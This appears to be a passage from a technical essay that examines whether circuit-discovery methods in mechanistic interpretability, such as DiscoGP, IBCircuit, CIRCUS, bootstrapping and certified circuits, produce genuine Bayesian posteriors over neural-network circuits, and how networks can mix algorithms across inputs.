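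Statisticians also routinely use MCMC for a similar problem, choosing which variables to include in a regression. *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2015) proves that a simple chain can converge quickly if the analyst rules out unrealistically large models. Under similar assumptions, Zhou, Yang and colleagues designed a chain whose convergence time doesn't depend on the number of variables (*Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, 2021). These proofs show that yes-or-no choices don't in themselves prevent fast convergence, but they don't cover ablation masks.

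The third reason is better. A GFlowNet can generalise between similar masks, and once trained it produces independent samples without a long chain. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) predicts that this advantage depends on structure in the rewards. If the high-reward objects are scattered at random, a GFlowNet shouldn't do much better than MCMC. In Deleu's test on real protein data, the two approaches gave similar results. The GFlowNet's graphs differed from a reference graph by 22.9 links on average, compared with 21.8 and 22.7 for two MCMC methods. For 24 task units, running both would have taken little compute and given an informative comparison.

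### A mask is an intervention

A posterior over explanations should narrow as experiments accumulate, but the mask distribution doesn't, even though the researchers ran every possible zero ablation of the layer. It stays spread out because the network can still do the task under many different ablations, not because the researchers are uncertain about the network, since they know the accuracy of every mask.

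If we read each successful mask as a claim that the units it keeps are sufficient, several such claims can be true at once, as in the XOR network, so a posterior shouldn't divide probability among them. Model averaging doesn't work either, because an average over masks would predict the behaviour of a network with randomly chosen damage, but the analyst wants to predict the behaviour of the intact network or the effect of a particular new intervention.

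A posterior over circuits requires candidates that predict the result of every mask. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires any subset of components that includes all the important ones to be sufficient to compute the output. An analyst could add that a subset missing any important component should fail. Each candidate would then predict success for some masks and failure for the rest.

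In a hypothetical layer of three units, the task needs only unit 1. Accuracy is 0.95 when the mask keeps unit 1 and 0.50 otherwise, and the analyst counts 0.95 as success. There are eight masks and eight possible circuits. The table uses the odds for the mask distribution. For the circuits, it uses equal priors, a 5% error rate and the assumption that the eight results are independent.

| Set of units | Probability as a mask | Probability as the circuit |
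|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.994 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.24 | under 0.001 |
| each of the four sets without unit 1 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

Both columns use the same eight experiments. The mask distribution assigns equal probability to the four successful masks, while the circuit posterior identifies the unit 1 circuit, because only that circuit predicts all eight results.

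For the real network, the analyst would need a more flexible list of candidates, including circuits in which either of two units suffices, and would also have to predict graded accuracies and allow for correlated results. The 16.8 million accuracies that Nam and colleagues calculated for each task would suit this analysis very well, and the analyst wouldn't need to run any more ablations.

### A prior that expects 12 units

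A circuit posterior would also need a different prior. When all masks are equally probable, each unit has a 50% chance of being kept, so a mask keeps 12 of the 24 units on average, and about 94% of masks keep between 8 and 16. This uniform prior is convenient for measuring importance, because an irrelevant unit stays at 50% and scores zero. But as a prior over circuits, it would mean that the analyst expects half the layer to be involved in every task.

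Statisticians encountered this problem when choosing variables for regressions. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) describes a study of 4,088 genes in which the uniform prior gave most genes a posterior probability of around 0.5, so the posterior mostly reproduced the prior. Another prior, suggested by Harold Jeffreys, gives every model size the same total probability. With this prior, one gene had a posterior probability of 0.97, and 97% of the genes were below 0.005.

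Jeffreys's prior also makes it harder to add a first variable when there are more candidates, which guards against chance findings. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) gives the prior odds for the empty model over a particular one-variable model as 30 to 1 with 30 variables and 60 to 1 with 60. But Jeffreys's prior gives the full model the same probability as the empty one. Berger and colleagues report an obesity study with 47 variables in which the full model came out most probable, which they found implausible. One alternative they examine is a harmonic prior, which makes the total probability of models with d variables proportional to 1/(1 + d).

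For circuits drawn from 24 units, the three priors give:

| Prior | Expected size of the circuit | Probability of five units or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over subsets | 12 | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 12 | 24% |
| Harmonic | 5.6 | 64% |

The harmonic prior seems the most reasonable of these if the analyst expects tasks to use a small part of the layer. But the task units' activations suggest that some tasks use many of them, and a prior that strongly favours small circuits could hide this. The choice of prior will matter more in larger networks, where the analyst can test only a tiny fraction of the masks and more circuits will remain tied.

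## Stand-ins for a posterior in language-model circuits

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 9,800 digits. Nam and colleagues ran every possible circuit for 24 units, but nobody can do that for GPT-2 small. To express uncertainty about a circuit in a language model, researchers instead give each component or connection a number between 0 and 1. Some train a random mask, and others repeat a search and count how often it selects each connection.

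Several papers call the numbers in this section posteriors or compare them to posteriors. The numbers are all stand-ins, because none comes from a stated prior and likelihood over a list of candidate circuits.

### The objective behind a learned mask

Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior over too many candidates to list. Let m be a mask like those for the semantic network, but over connections instead of units. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions q(m), then adjusts q to minimise

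F(q) = 𝔼_q[−log p(T|m)] + KL[q(m) ‖ p(m)]

The first term contains the likelihood, and it is large when masks drawn from q explain the data badly. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior p(m). If q could take any form, the q that minimizes the objective would be the exact posterior.

The prior term has two parts:

KL[q(m) ‖ p(m)] = 𝔼_q[−log p(m)] − H(q)

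The entropy term H(q) favors a q that spreads its probability over many masks. Without it, the best q puts all its probability on the most probable mask, even if other masks are almost as probable.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, train masks with an objective close to this one. Their method, DiscoGP, gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e, adds fresh noise at every training step, and keeps the connection if the total is above zero. The noise is the difference between two random draws from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the probability of keeping the connection exactly σ(l_e) = 1/(1 + exp(−l_e)). This is a Gumbel-sigmoid mask. DiscoGP can mask individual weights too, but the version for connections minimises

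−Σ log p_m(ŷ|x) + λ_c L_complete + (λ_s/|E|) Σ σ(l_e)

Here ŷ is the full network's answer to prompt x, p_m is the output of the masked network, and |E| is the number of connections.

The first term acts as the likelihood, with the full network's answers as the data. The last term acts as the prior. If each connection independently had a prior probability π of belonging to the circuit, 𝔼_q[−log p(m)] would be a constant plus log((1 − π)/π) times the expected number of connections kept under q, which is the same form as the sparsity penalty. An analyst who expected circuits to use 3% of the connections would set the penalty to about 3.5 per connection. The middle term, L_complete, favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the network close to giving every answer the same probability. This is a requirement on the circuit rather than an observation, so it fits a loss-based posterior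 better than a likelihood.

DiscoGP's objective has no entropy term, so training searches for one best mask and the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as it converges. A final probability of 0.99 for a connection shows that the optimiser has converged on including it, but the evidence may not have ruled out circuits without it.

DiscoGP works well as a search method. Yu and colleagues tested it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Its circuit kept 3% of the connections and, with all the others set to zero, scored the right name above the wrong one every time. A circuit of similar size from ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. But this comparison favours DiscoGP, because ACDC had selected its circuit using activations from other prompts as replacements instead of zeros.

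A mask may also perform a task partly because the mask itself was trained. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to speech networks and included a control with random weights. On a task with 15 vowels, masks trained on the pretrained HuBERT network reached 89% accuracy on test data, and masks trained on the random network reached 77%. HuBERT itself, with a trained classifier on top, reached 80%. The 12-point gap between the masks suggests that pretraining matters, but masking the untrained network was enough to get most of the performance. These masks covered weights as well as connections, so they had far more free parameters than a mask over connections alone.

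### Noise levels in IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, do use the words "prior" and "posterior", but for distributions over activations. They replace each attention head's activation h with a mixture

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the head's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ, and λ is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. A second version does the same for connections. The method trains every λ at once to minimise

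(1/N) Σ KL[y ‖ y_c] + β KL[q(C|G) ‖ p(C)]

The sum runs over N prompts, y is the full network's output, and y_c is its output when noise is added to the activations. This is an information-bottleneck objective, used to preserve the output while letting through as little information as possible about the network G. The first term is the likelihood part and equals, up to a constant, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the noisy network gives to an answer drawn from the full network. The second term compares the noisy activations with a Gaussian prior, and β sets its weight.

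If the prior for one activation is the same Gaussian as the noise, the standard formula for the second term is

KL = −log(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(h − μ)²/σ² − 1]

This is zero at λ = 0. For an activation that varies by its usual amount, it averages 0.4 at λ = 0.5 and 2.2 at λ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Under the prior, therefore, every component transmits pure noise, and a component has to improve the output enough to offset the penalty for the signal it carries.

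A λ of 0.7 means that 70% of the mixture is signal, not that the head has a 70% chance of belonging to the circuit. Adding prompts also doesn't concentrate the result as it would a posterior, because the first term is an average and its weight relative to the prior doesn't change with N. Bian and colleagues finally keep the components with the highest λ, up to a number the user chooses, so they also report one circuit.

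In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the published indirect-object circuit better than ACDC and two other methods, but it recovered the greater-than circuit less well than ACDC. Shi and colleagues found that both published circuits fail all three ideal tests, so matching these circuits is weak evidence that the method works.

### One of two connections, but not both

DiscoGP draws the noise for each connection independently, so its distribution over circuits is a product of separate probabilities. Such a distribution can't represent uncertainty about which of two connections belongs to the circuit when exactly one of them does.

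Suppose the correct posterior is evenly split between a circuit with only connection a and a circuit with only connection b. The two obvious ways to approximate it with independent probabilities are to match each connection's 50% chance of being present and to minimise F(q).

| Circuit contains | Correct posterior | Matching each connection | Minimising F(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
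| only a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| only b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Matching puts half of the probability on circuits that the posterior rules out. Minimising F(q) avoids those circuits, but only by putting all of the probability on either a or b. The table shows a, but another random start could give b. An analyst would then report complete certainty in one of them, even though the posterior gives them equal probability.

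Errors become more likely in larger circuits. With ten such pairs, only about 0.1% of masks drawn from the matched probabilities contain exactly one connection from every pair. Averaging predictions over these masks would therefore mostly use circuits that have little or no posterior probability.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in GPT-2 small. They identified three connections that are enough for the model to choose the right name in 87% of indirect-object sentences when every other connection is set to zero. In the full network, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher after they removed any one of the three, but fell to about 31% after they removed any two.

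As with backup heads, scoring connections by removing one at a time would make all three look irrelevant. Independent probabilities also can't represent the requirement that at least two of the three be present. If each had a probability of 2/3, about 26% of sampled masks would lack two or more of them. To preserve this requirement, researchers have to store whole masks or use a sampler that chooses connections one at a time, based on its earlier choices, like the GFlowNet for the semantic network.

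### Counting across pruning settings

Inclusion frequencies address a different concern, that the circuit depends on the analyst's arbitrary choices. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures this dependence for attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes one prompt and one output word. Its nodes are mostly learned features, and its weighted connections estimate the direct effect of one node on another. Researchers prune the graph with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for connections, and different thresholds leave different circuits.

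CIRCUS computes the graph once and prunes it with B different settings. The score of a connection is

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Connections with s(e) = 1 form the core. Those with scores from 0.5 up to 1 are "contingent", and Parekh labels the rest "noise".

If each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, the core is just the strictest setting's circuit, so the settings should not be nested. Parekh first tried three nested settings, and the core matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. He then combined strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for connections, and the reverse. With nine such settings, the core matched a single setting's circuit on 8 of the 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and on none of the 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B.

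With these nine settings, the core kept 81% of the graph's total influence on Gemma and 89% on Llama, and was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. (The ICML 2026 abstract of *CIRCUS* reports 28 times smaller and 86% of the influence.) The core beat an equal number of the most influential connections on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of 20 Llama prompts. It beat random connections from the union on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts and 20 of 20 Llama prompts. With five settings, however, it beat random connections on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts, so the result depends on which settings are counted.

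Parekh also tested the core by copying the activations of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes, 1.6 for nodes of similar influence and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. The core as a whole clearly matters to the output. The evidence for individual scores is weaker, because the rank correlation between a connection's score and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29 in an analysis with three settings.

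He states that s(e) is a frequency over the chosen settings and not a posterior, although he compares it to the inclusion probabilities that Bayesians compute when choosing variables. The missing part is the likelihood. Write b for a setting and C_b for the circuit it leaves. The two quantities are

s(e) = Σ (1/B) 𝟙[e ∈ C_b]

P(e|T) = Σ p(b|T) 𝟙[e ∈ C_b]

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the first formula, every setting keeps its equal prior weight, even if its circuit fails every intervention. Suppose six of nine settings keep a connection, so its score is 0.67. If those six circuits each have a tenth of the likelihood of the other three, P(e|T) is 6/36, or 0.17.

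Parekh chose counting because he considers posterior inference unnecessary for such a small grid of thresholds. But the small grid also makes the posterior easy to compute, since it needs only nine likelihoods.

In another check, he plotted each score against the share of held-out settings that kept the connection, and the points fell on the diagonal. The plot resembles a calibration test, but the agreement follows from arithmetic, because a connection that survives in two of three settings also survives in two of the three when each is held out in turn.

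### Changing the prompts

Other studies hold the method fixed and vary the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues did this with EAP-IG, a fast method that scores connections by multiplying the change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. They ran it on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and varied the prompts in three ways.

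For the bootstrap, the researchers resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search on each sample. They also generated new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts for two of the tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

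| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so it is odd that it produced more variation than new datasets did. The datasets may have differed in size or in some other way, or the bootstrap may exaggerate the uncertainty here.

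Changing the method's options had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one set of options gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, and each disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts. On the indirect-object task, some circuits shared only one connection, but all disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Those differences are weak evidence about whether several good explanations exist, because none of the circuits matched the network well.

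Méloux and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped circuits are a first approximation of a posterior over graphs. In simple problems with a flat prior and plenty of data, a bootstrap distribution does resemble a posterior. But here it describes uncertainty about which connections the method would select if it had unlimited prompts. That uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, until each connection appears in nearly all of the bootstrapped circuits or almost none. More data doesn't reduce the uncertainty between two equally good circuits, and the bootstrap wouldn't show this uncertainty if the method consistently picked the same one. Méloux and colleagues also note that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of the variation may be noise that a better method would remove.

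In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) removed some of the variation between circuits found from different prompt samples. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from one prompt to another and gives the sensitivity at each step equal weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changed. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. How often a connection appears can therefore depend on the scoring formula, even when the network and prompts are the same.

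They also found circuits for 1,000 individual sentences about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If a dataset mixes such templates, the frequency of a connection depends partly on how common each template is. A frequency of 0.3 could mean that the network uses the connection on 30% of the prompts, rather than expressing uncertainty about whether the network uses it.

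### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee from inclusion frequencies. They delete each example from a dataset with probability p_del, run any circuit-finding method on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. The circuit includes a component if its inclusion probability is above a threshold τ, and excludes it if its exclusion probability is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, and the circuit omits the component.

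The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability p_del^r, the random deletions remove all the examples that differ, and the search sees the same data as it would have seen before. The inclusion probability can therefore change by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that started above τ stays above one half as long as r is no larger than

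log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del

rounded down. With their usual settings for images, p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows one change. The largest radius they report is 59 changes, and the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the decision about a component can't change within this radius. Their calculation seems to support only the weaker claim that the majority can't change. For example, the search might always select a component unless the data contain one particular picture. Without that picture, the component's inclusion probability is 100%. If someone swaps the picture in, the probability drops to 60%, the chance that the random deletions remove the picture. This is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would now abstain.

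They describe τ as the "posterior mass" needed for a decision but specify no prior or likelihood. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of search method or ablation type, and a component can pass because the search makes the same mistake on every subset.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer connections on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7% of the time, but a faithful explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would have scored 100%.

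### How the search method affects a frequency

Suppose connections a and b are interchangeable, and a search removes any connection whose loss makes no difference. If the search tests a first, it removes a because b is still there, and then it has to keep b.

| Order of testing | Frequency of a | Frequency of b | Frequency of "at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
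| random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same network, and only the last column is the same in each.

ACDC works backwards from the output and, within each layer, tests attention heads in numerical order, although the numbering has no meaning. With a fixed order and threshold it is largely deterministic, so repeated runs on the same prompts would give almost every selected connection a frequency of 1. When Chen and colleagues varied the order of the heads on the indirect-object task, 608 connections appeared in at least one run and 174 appeared in every run. The average circuit had 353 connections, so about half of a typical circuit depended on the order.

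They also deliberately searched for alternative circuits by running DiscoGP twice, the second time with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits for the indirect-object task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits ranked the correct name higher every time. On nine benchmark tasks, the pairs had Jaccard indices between 0.04 and 0.11, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

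A circuit counts as "equally faithful" here if it ranks the right answer above the wrong one, even if its probabilities differ a lot from the network's. Stricter criteria seem to leave fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues compared circuits that another search method, Edge Pruning, found from different random starts. The least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the method optimised performance on the task, and 0.34 when it had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word. A Bayesian would face the same choice of criterion when specifying a likelihood, and that choice would affect how many circuits remained plausible.

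Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections achieved over 90% accuracy without the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core, but in this case the connections with a frequency of 1 can do most of the task.

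It is harder to say whether the network needs those connections. The three connections described earlier came from this group of 11. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. When they split the sentences into two templates by the order of the names, DiscoGP found sparse, accurate circuits for each template without the three connections. The high frequency therefore seems to come partly from requiring one circuit to handle both templates.

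### Rare connections that still matter

The clearest evidence about low frequencies comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared copying circuits. They sorted words into four bands by how common each word is in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three independently generated sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

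Circuits from the same band were barely more alike than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Connections that appeared in only one condition were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% of them appearing in all three runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections found in all five conditions, then added connections found in only one. This raised accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 to 3 points. The rare connections helped on other bands almost as much as on their own band, but they had no effect without the core. On the CIRCUS scale, each would score 0.2 and count as noise.

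One would expect this if many connections can do the same job and the search keeps a different selection each time. In that case, no single connection is essential, so each has a low frequency, but the circuit still needs enough of them.

A strict consensus can therefore remove too much. The core recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. A looser core, made of connections found in most conditions, recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The right cut-off depends on how much redundancy the network has, which can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

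Researchers could get closer to a posterior by keeping the whole circuits from repeated searches. They could list the distinct circuits, merge interchangeable ones, and weight each group by a stated prior and its likelihood on interventions that the search didn't use. They should ignore how many times the search returned each circuit, because weighting by that count would make the order in which ACDC tests attention heads act as a prior. The list would still contain only circuits that the search can find.

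## Averaging over algorithms when the network may use more than one

The subject-verb circuits differ between sentence templates, which suggests that a network can produce the same kind of answer in different ways on different inputs. Model averaging doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that one candidate is true for all the data and that the analyst doesn't know which.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. Algorithm A adds the first two and then the third, while algorithm B adds the last two and then the first. The analyst has found the activations that hold the intermediate sum, whichever sum it is, and copies them from a run on the source input 4, 5, 9 into a run on a base input. With the base input 1, 2, 3, A predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and B predicts 1 + 14 = 15. With the base input 7, 1, 2, A predicts 9 + 2 = 11 and B predicts 7 + 14 = 21.

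| What the network does | Output for 1, 2, 3 after the swap | Output for 7, 1, 2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one algorithm throughout, equally likely to be A or B | 12 if A, 15 if B | 11 if A, 21 if B |
| Switches, using A if the first number is small and B if it is large | 12 | 21 |
| Blends A and B equally | 12 and 15, at 50% each | 11 and 21, at 50% each |

Without a swap, the network gives the right totals in all three cases. Averaged over the two swaps, the probability of A's answer is 50% in all three cases. But if the first swap gives 12, an analyst who knows that the network uses a single algorithm now expects 11 from the second swap, while the switching network will give 21. The blend is visible in a single run of the first swap, because the network's own output splits the probability between 12 and 15. The output of a network that uses one algorithm is never split this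 way, although an analyst who doesn't know which algorithm it uses would predict 12 and 15 with those same probabilities.

A posterior can be badly misleading if the network switches between A and B depending on the input, but the list contains only "A on every input" and "B on every input". With the usual 5% error rate and 100 swaps, 50 on each kind of input, the posterior stays at 50% each, just as it would with no data. If 52 of the swaps happen to use inputs with a small first number, where the network uses A, the odds are about 130,000 to one in favour of "A on every input", which is wrong for half of the network's inputs. Model averaging works normally once someone thinks of the switching rule and adds it to the list, because that rule predicts all 100 results.

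*Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) studies how many variables an experimenter must intervene on at once to find a variable's causes when the data come from a mixture of causal graphs. The problem is easier for neural networks in one respect, because the analyst can rerun the same input with as many different interventions as they like.

### Assigning each input to an algorithm

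Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of switching in GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model until it could add any three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10. They wrote seven algorithms, each with one intermediate value: x, y, z, x + y, y + z, x + z or the total.

For each algorithm and layer, the experiment used distributed alignment search to look for a set of directions in the activations that could hold the intermediate value. This method rotates the activations, so it can find a value that is spread over many neurons. It adjusts the rotation until swapping the values along the chosen directions between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

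Pîslar and colleagues could locate x, y and z separately in the first four layers, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, most algorithms had partial interchange intervention accuracy, with x + y scoring higher than the other two partial sums. They think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes y it can use x but not z. The algorithm that represents only the total, which they call the trivial model, scored perfectly at every layer, but this doesn't show how the network adds, because copying all three numbers has the same effect as copying their sum.

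They point out that partial accuracy is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading. Their solution is a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each group. They build the groups as follows:

1. For each algorithm, test the swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
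2. Rank the inputs by how well they score with the others, then add them to a group for as long as the group's average score stays above a threshold λ.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
4. Give any leftover inputs to the trivial model.

The average score, called interchange intervention accuracy, measures faithfulness. The share of inputs outside the trivial model is called strength. Lowering λ allows a group to include more inputs but also allows more failed swaps. At layer 7, combinations such as z with y + z covered more of the 1,000 inputs than either algorithm alone when λ was between 0.9 and 1. The difference disappeared when λ was 0.8.

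The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. The network could work out the expression in brackets first, or it could use De Morgan's laws to turn the whole expression into (NOT X) OR Y. When every swap had to be correct, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs at layer 10. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. With λ = 0.8, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself.

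The increase at λ = 1 is only weak evidence of switching, because adding a second algorithm can't lower coverage. Suppose each pair of inputs had an 80% chance of passing in both directions, with no pattern to the failures. The largest group in which every pair passes would contain about 18 of the 64 inputs, and a second algorithm with similar failures could cover about 16 more. Coverage would rise from 28% to 53% without any switching. A simple rule found from half of the inputs would be stronger evidence if it predicted which algorithm fits each input in the other half.

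The score also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. If the 56 inputs in the best combination formed two equal groups, about half the pairs among them would not count. The groups may also reflect how far the network has got rather than different algorithms. At layer 7, it might already have added y and z for some inputs but not for others, while following the same steps for all. Pîslar and colleagues similarly describe their combined models as different points in one computational process.

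### Why the groups are not posterior probabilities

Pîslar and colleagues do not calculate a posterior. A coverage of 88% is a share of inputs, not the probability that an explanation is right. They had already scored every pair of inputs, so repeating the swaps would leave the figure at 88%. Their method also has no prior or likelihood. The researcher chooses λ, and the method assigns each input entirely to one algorithm, even if another fits it almost as well. Some of the algorithms are compatible, since a layer can hold both x + y and z, so a higher probability for one shouldn't require a lower probability for the other.

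An analyst could get a true posterior by treating every possible assignment of inputs to algorithms as a candidate. With 64 inputs and three algorithms, there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and specifying one takes about 101 bits. A rule such as "use the second algorithm when X is negated" takes far fewer bits. Under a description-length prior and a 5% error rate, an arbitrary assignment would have to correct about 24 independent predictions to make up for its 101 bits. This would be easy with thousands of independent swaps, but swaps that share an input are unlikely to be independent.

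### Three mechanisms in the same run

Networks can also blend algorithms within a single run. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They considered three ways to retrieve "Ann":

- a positional mechanism, which uses the fact that the answer is in the second clause
- a lexical mechanism, which looks for the clause containing "pie"
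- a reflexive mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to "Ann"

They chose pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms predict different answers after a swap. With 20 clauses, position determined the answers of a small Gemma model when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They then modelled the raw score for the name in clause i as

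score(i) = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex 𝟙[i = i_L] + w_ref 𝟙[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve because the positional signal spreads to neighbouring clauses. The weights for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms and the width σ of the bell curve all vary with the clause.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of three clauses and fitted the weights to 70% of the averaged results. The blend's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard account, in which the model picks out one clause by position alone, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every clause the same probability.

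These weights measure how strongly each mechanism affects the output, so they aren't a posterior. A posterior that treated each of the three mechanisms as a complete explanation would eventually concentrate on whichever matched the model most closely, even though the model uses all three. The formula also differs from model averaging because it adds raw scores before converting them into probabilities, while model averaging averages the probabilities.

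### Transformers that memorise and generalise

The most detailed Bayesian treatment of a mixture of algorithms concerns in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own fixed mix of colours, and the transformer has to predict the next ball.

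They compared the transformer with two ideal strategies. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the D training urns and calculates how likely each one is to be the source of the balls. The generalising predictor's prior is the distribution that the urns were drawn from, so its predictions depend mainly on the proportions of colours seen so far. For example, if there are two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red, and the first three balls are red, the memorising predictor gives a probability of 0.90 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor, starting from a uniform prior over mixes, gives 0.80.

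Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two:

output = P(M) × memorising prediction + P(G) × generalising prediction

With equal weights, the example gives 0.85. The weights come from a posterior over the two strategies. Its prior favours simple strategies:

p(Q) ∝ 2^(−K(Q)^β)

K(Q) is the Kolmogorov complexity of strategy Q. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compress the strategy's code and data with several programs and take the smallest result. Memorising requires a record of every urn, so it becomes more complex as D grows. The parameter β sets how heavily complexity counts.

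They don't multiply the probabilities of individual training sequences to get the likelihood. They assume that the transformer's loss falls as a power of the number of training steps N, as it often does in practice, and derive from this how quickly evidence accumulates. The log posterior odds are

log[P(M)/P(G)] = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. ΔK^β is the difference between the two values of K^β, multiplied by log 2. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs.

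Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the formula favours generalising. As N grows, the loss term overtakes it and the transformer should start to memorise. With more urns this happens later, and the delay grows faster than the number of urns. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the delay, provided ΔL stayed the same.

The fit is very good. Across experiments with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. However, a single strategy explains most of the behaviour except near the crossover, so much of the fit probably comes from conditions in which one weight is close to 1 and averaging makes little difference.

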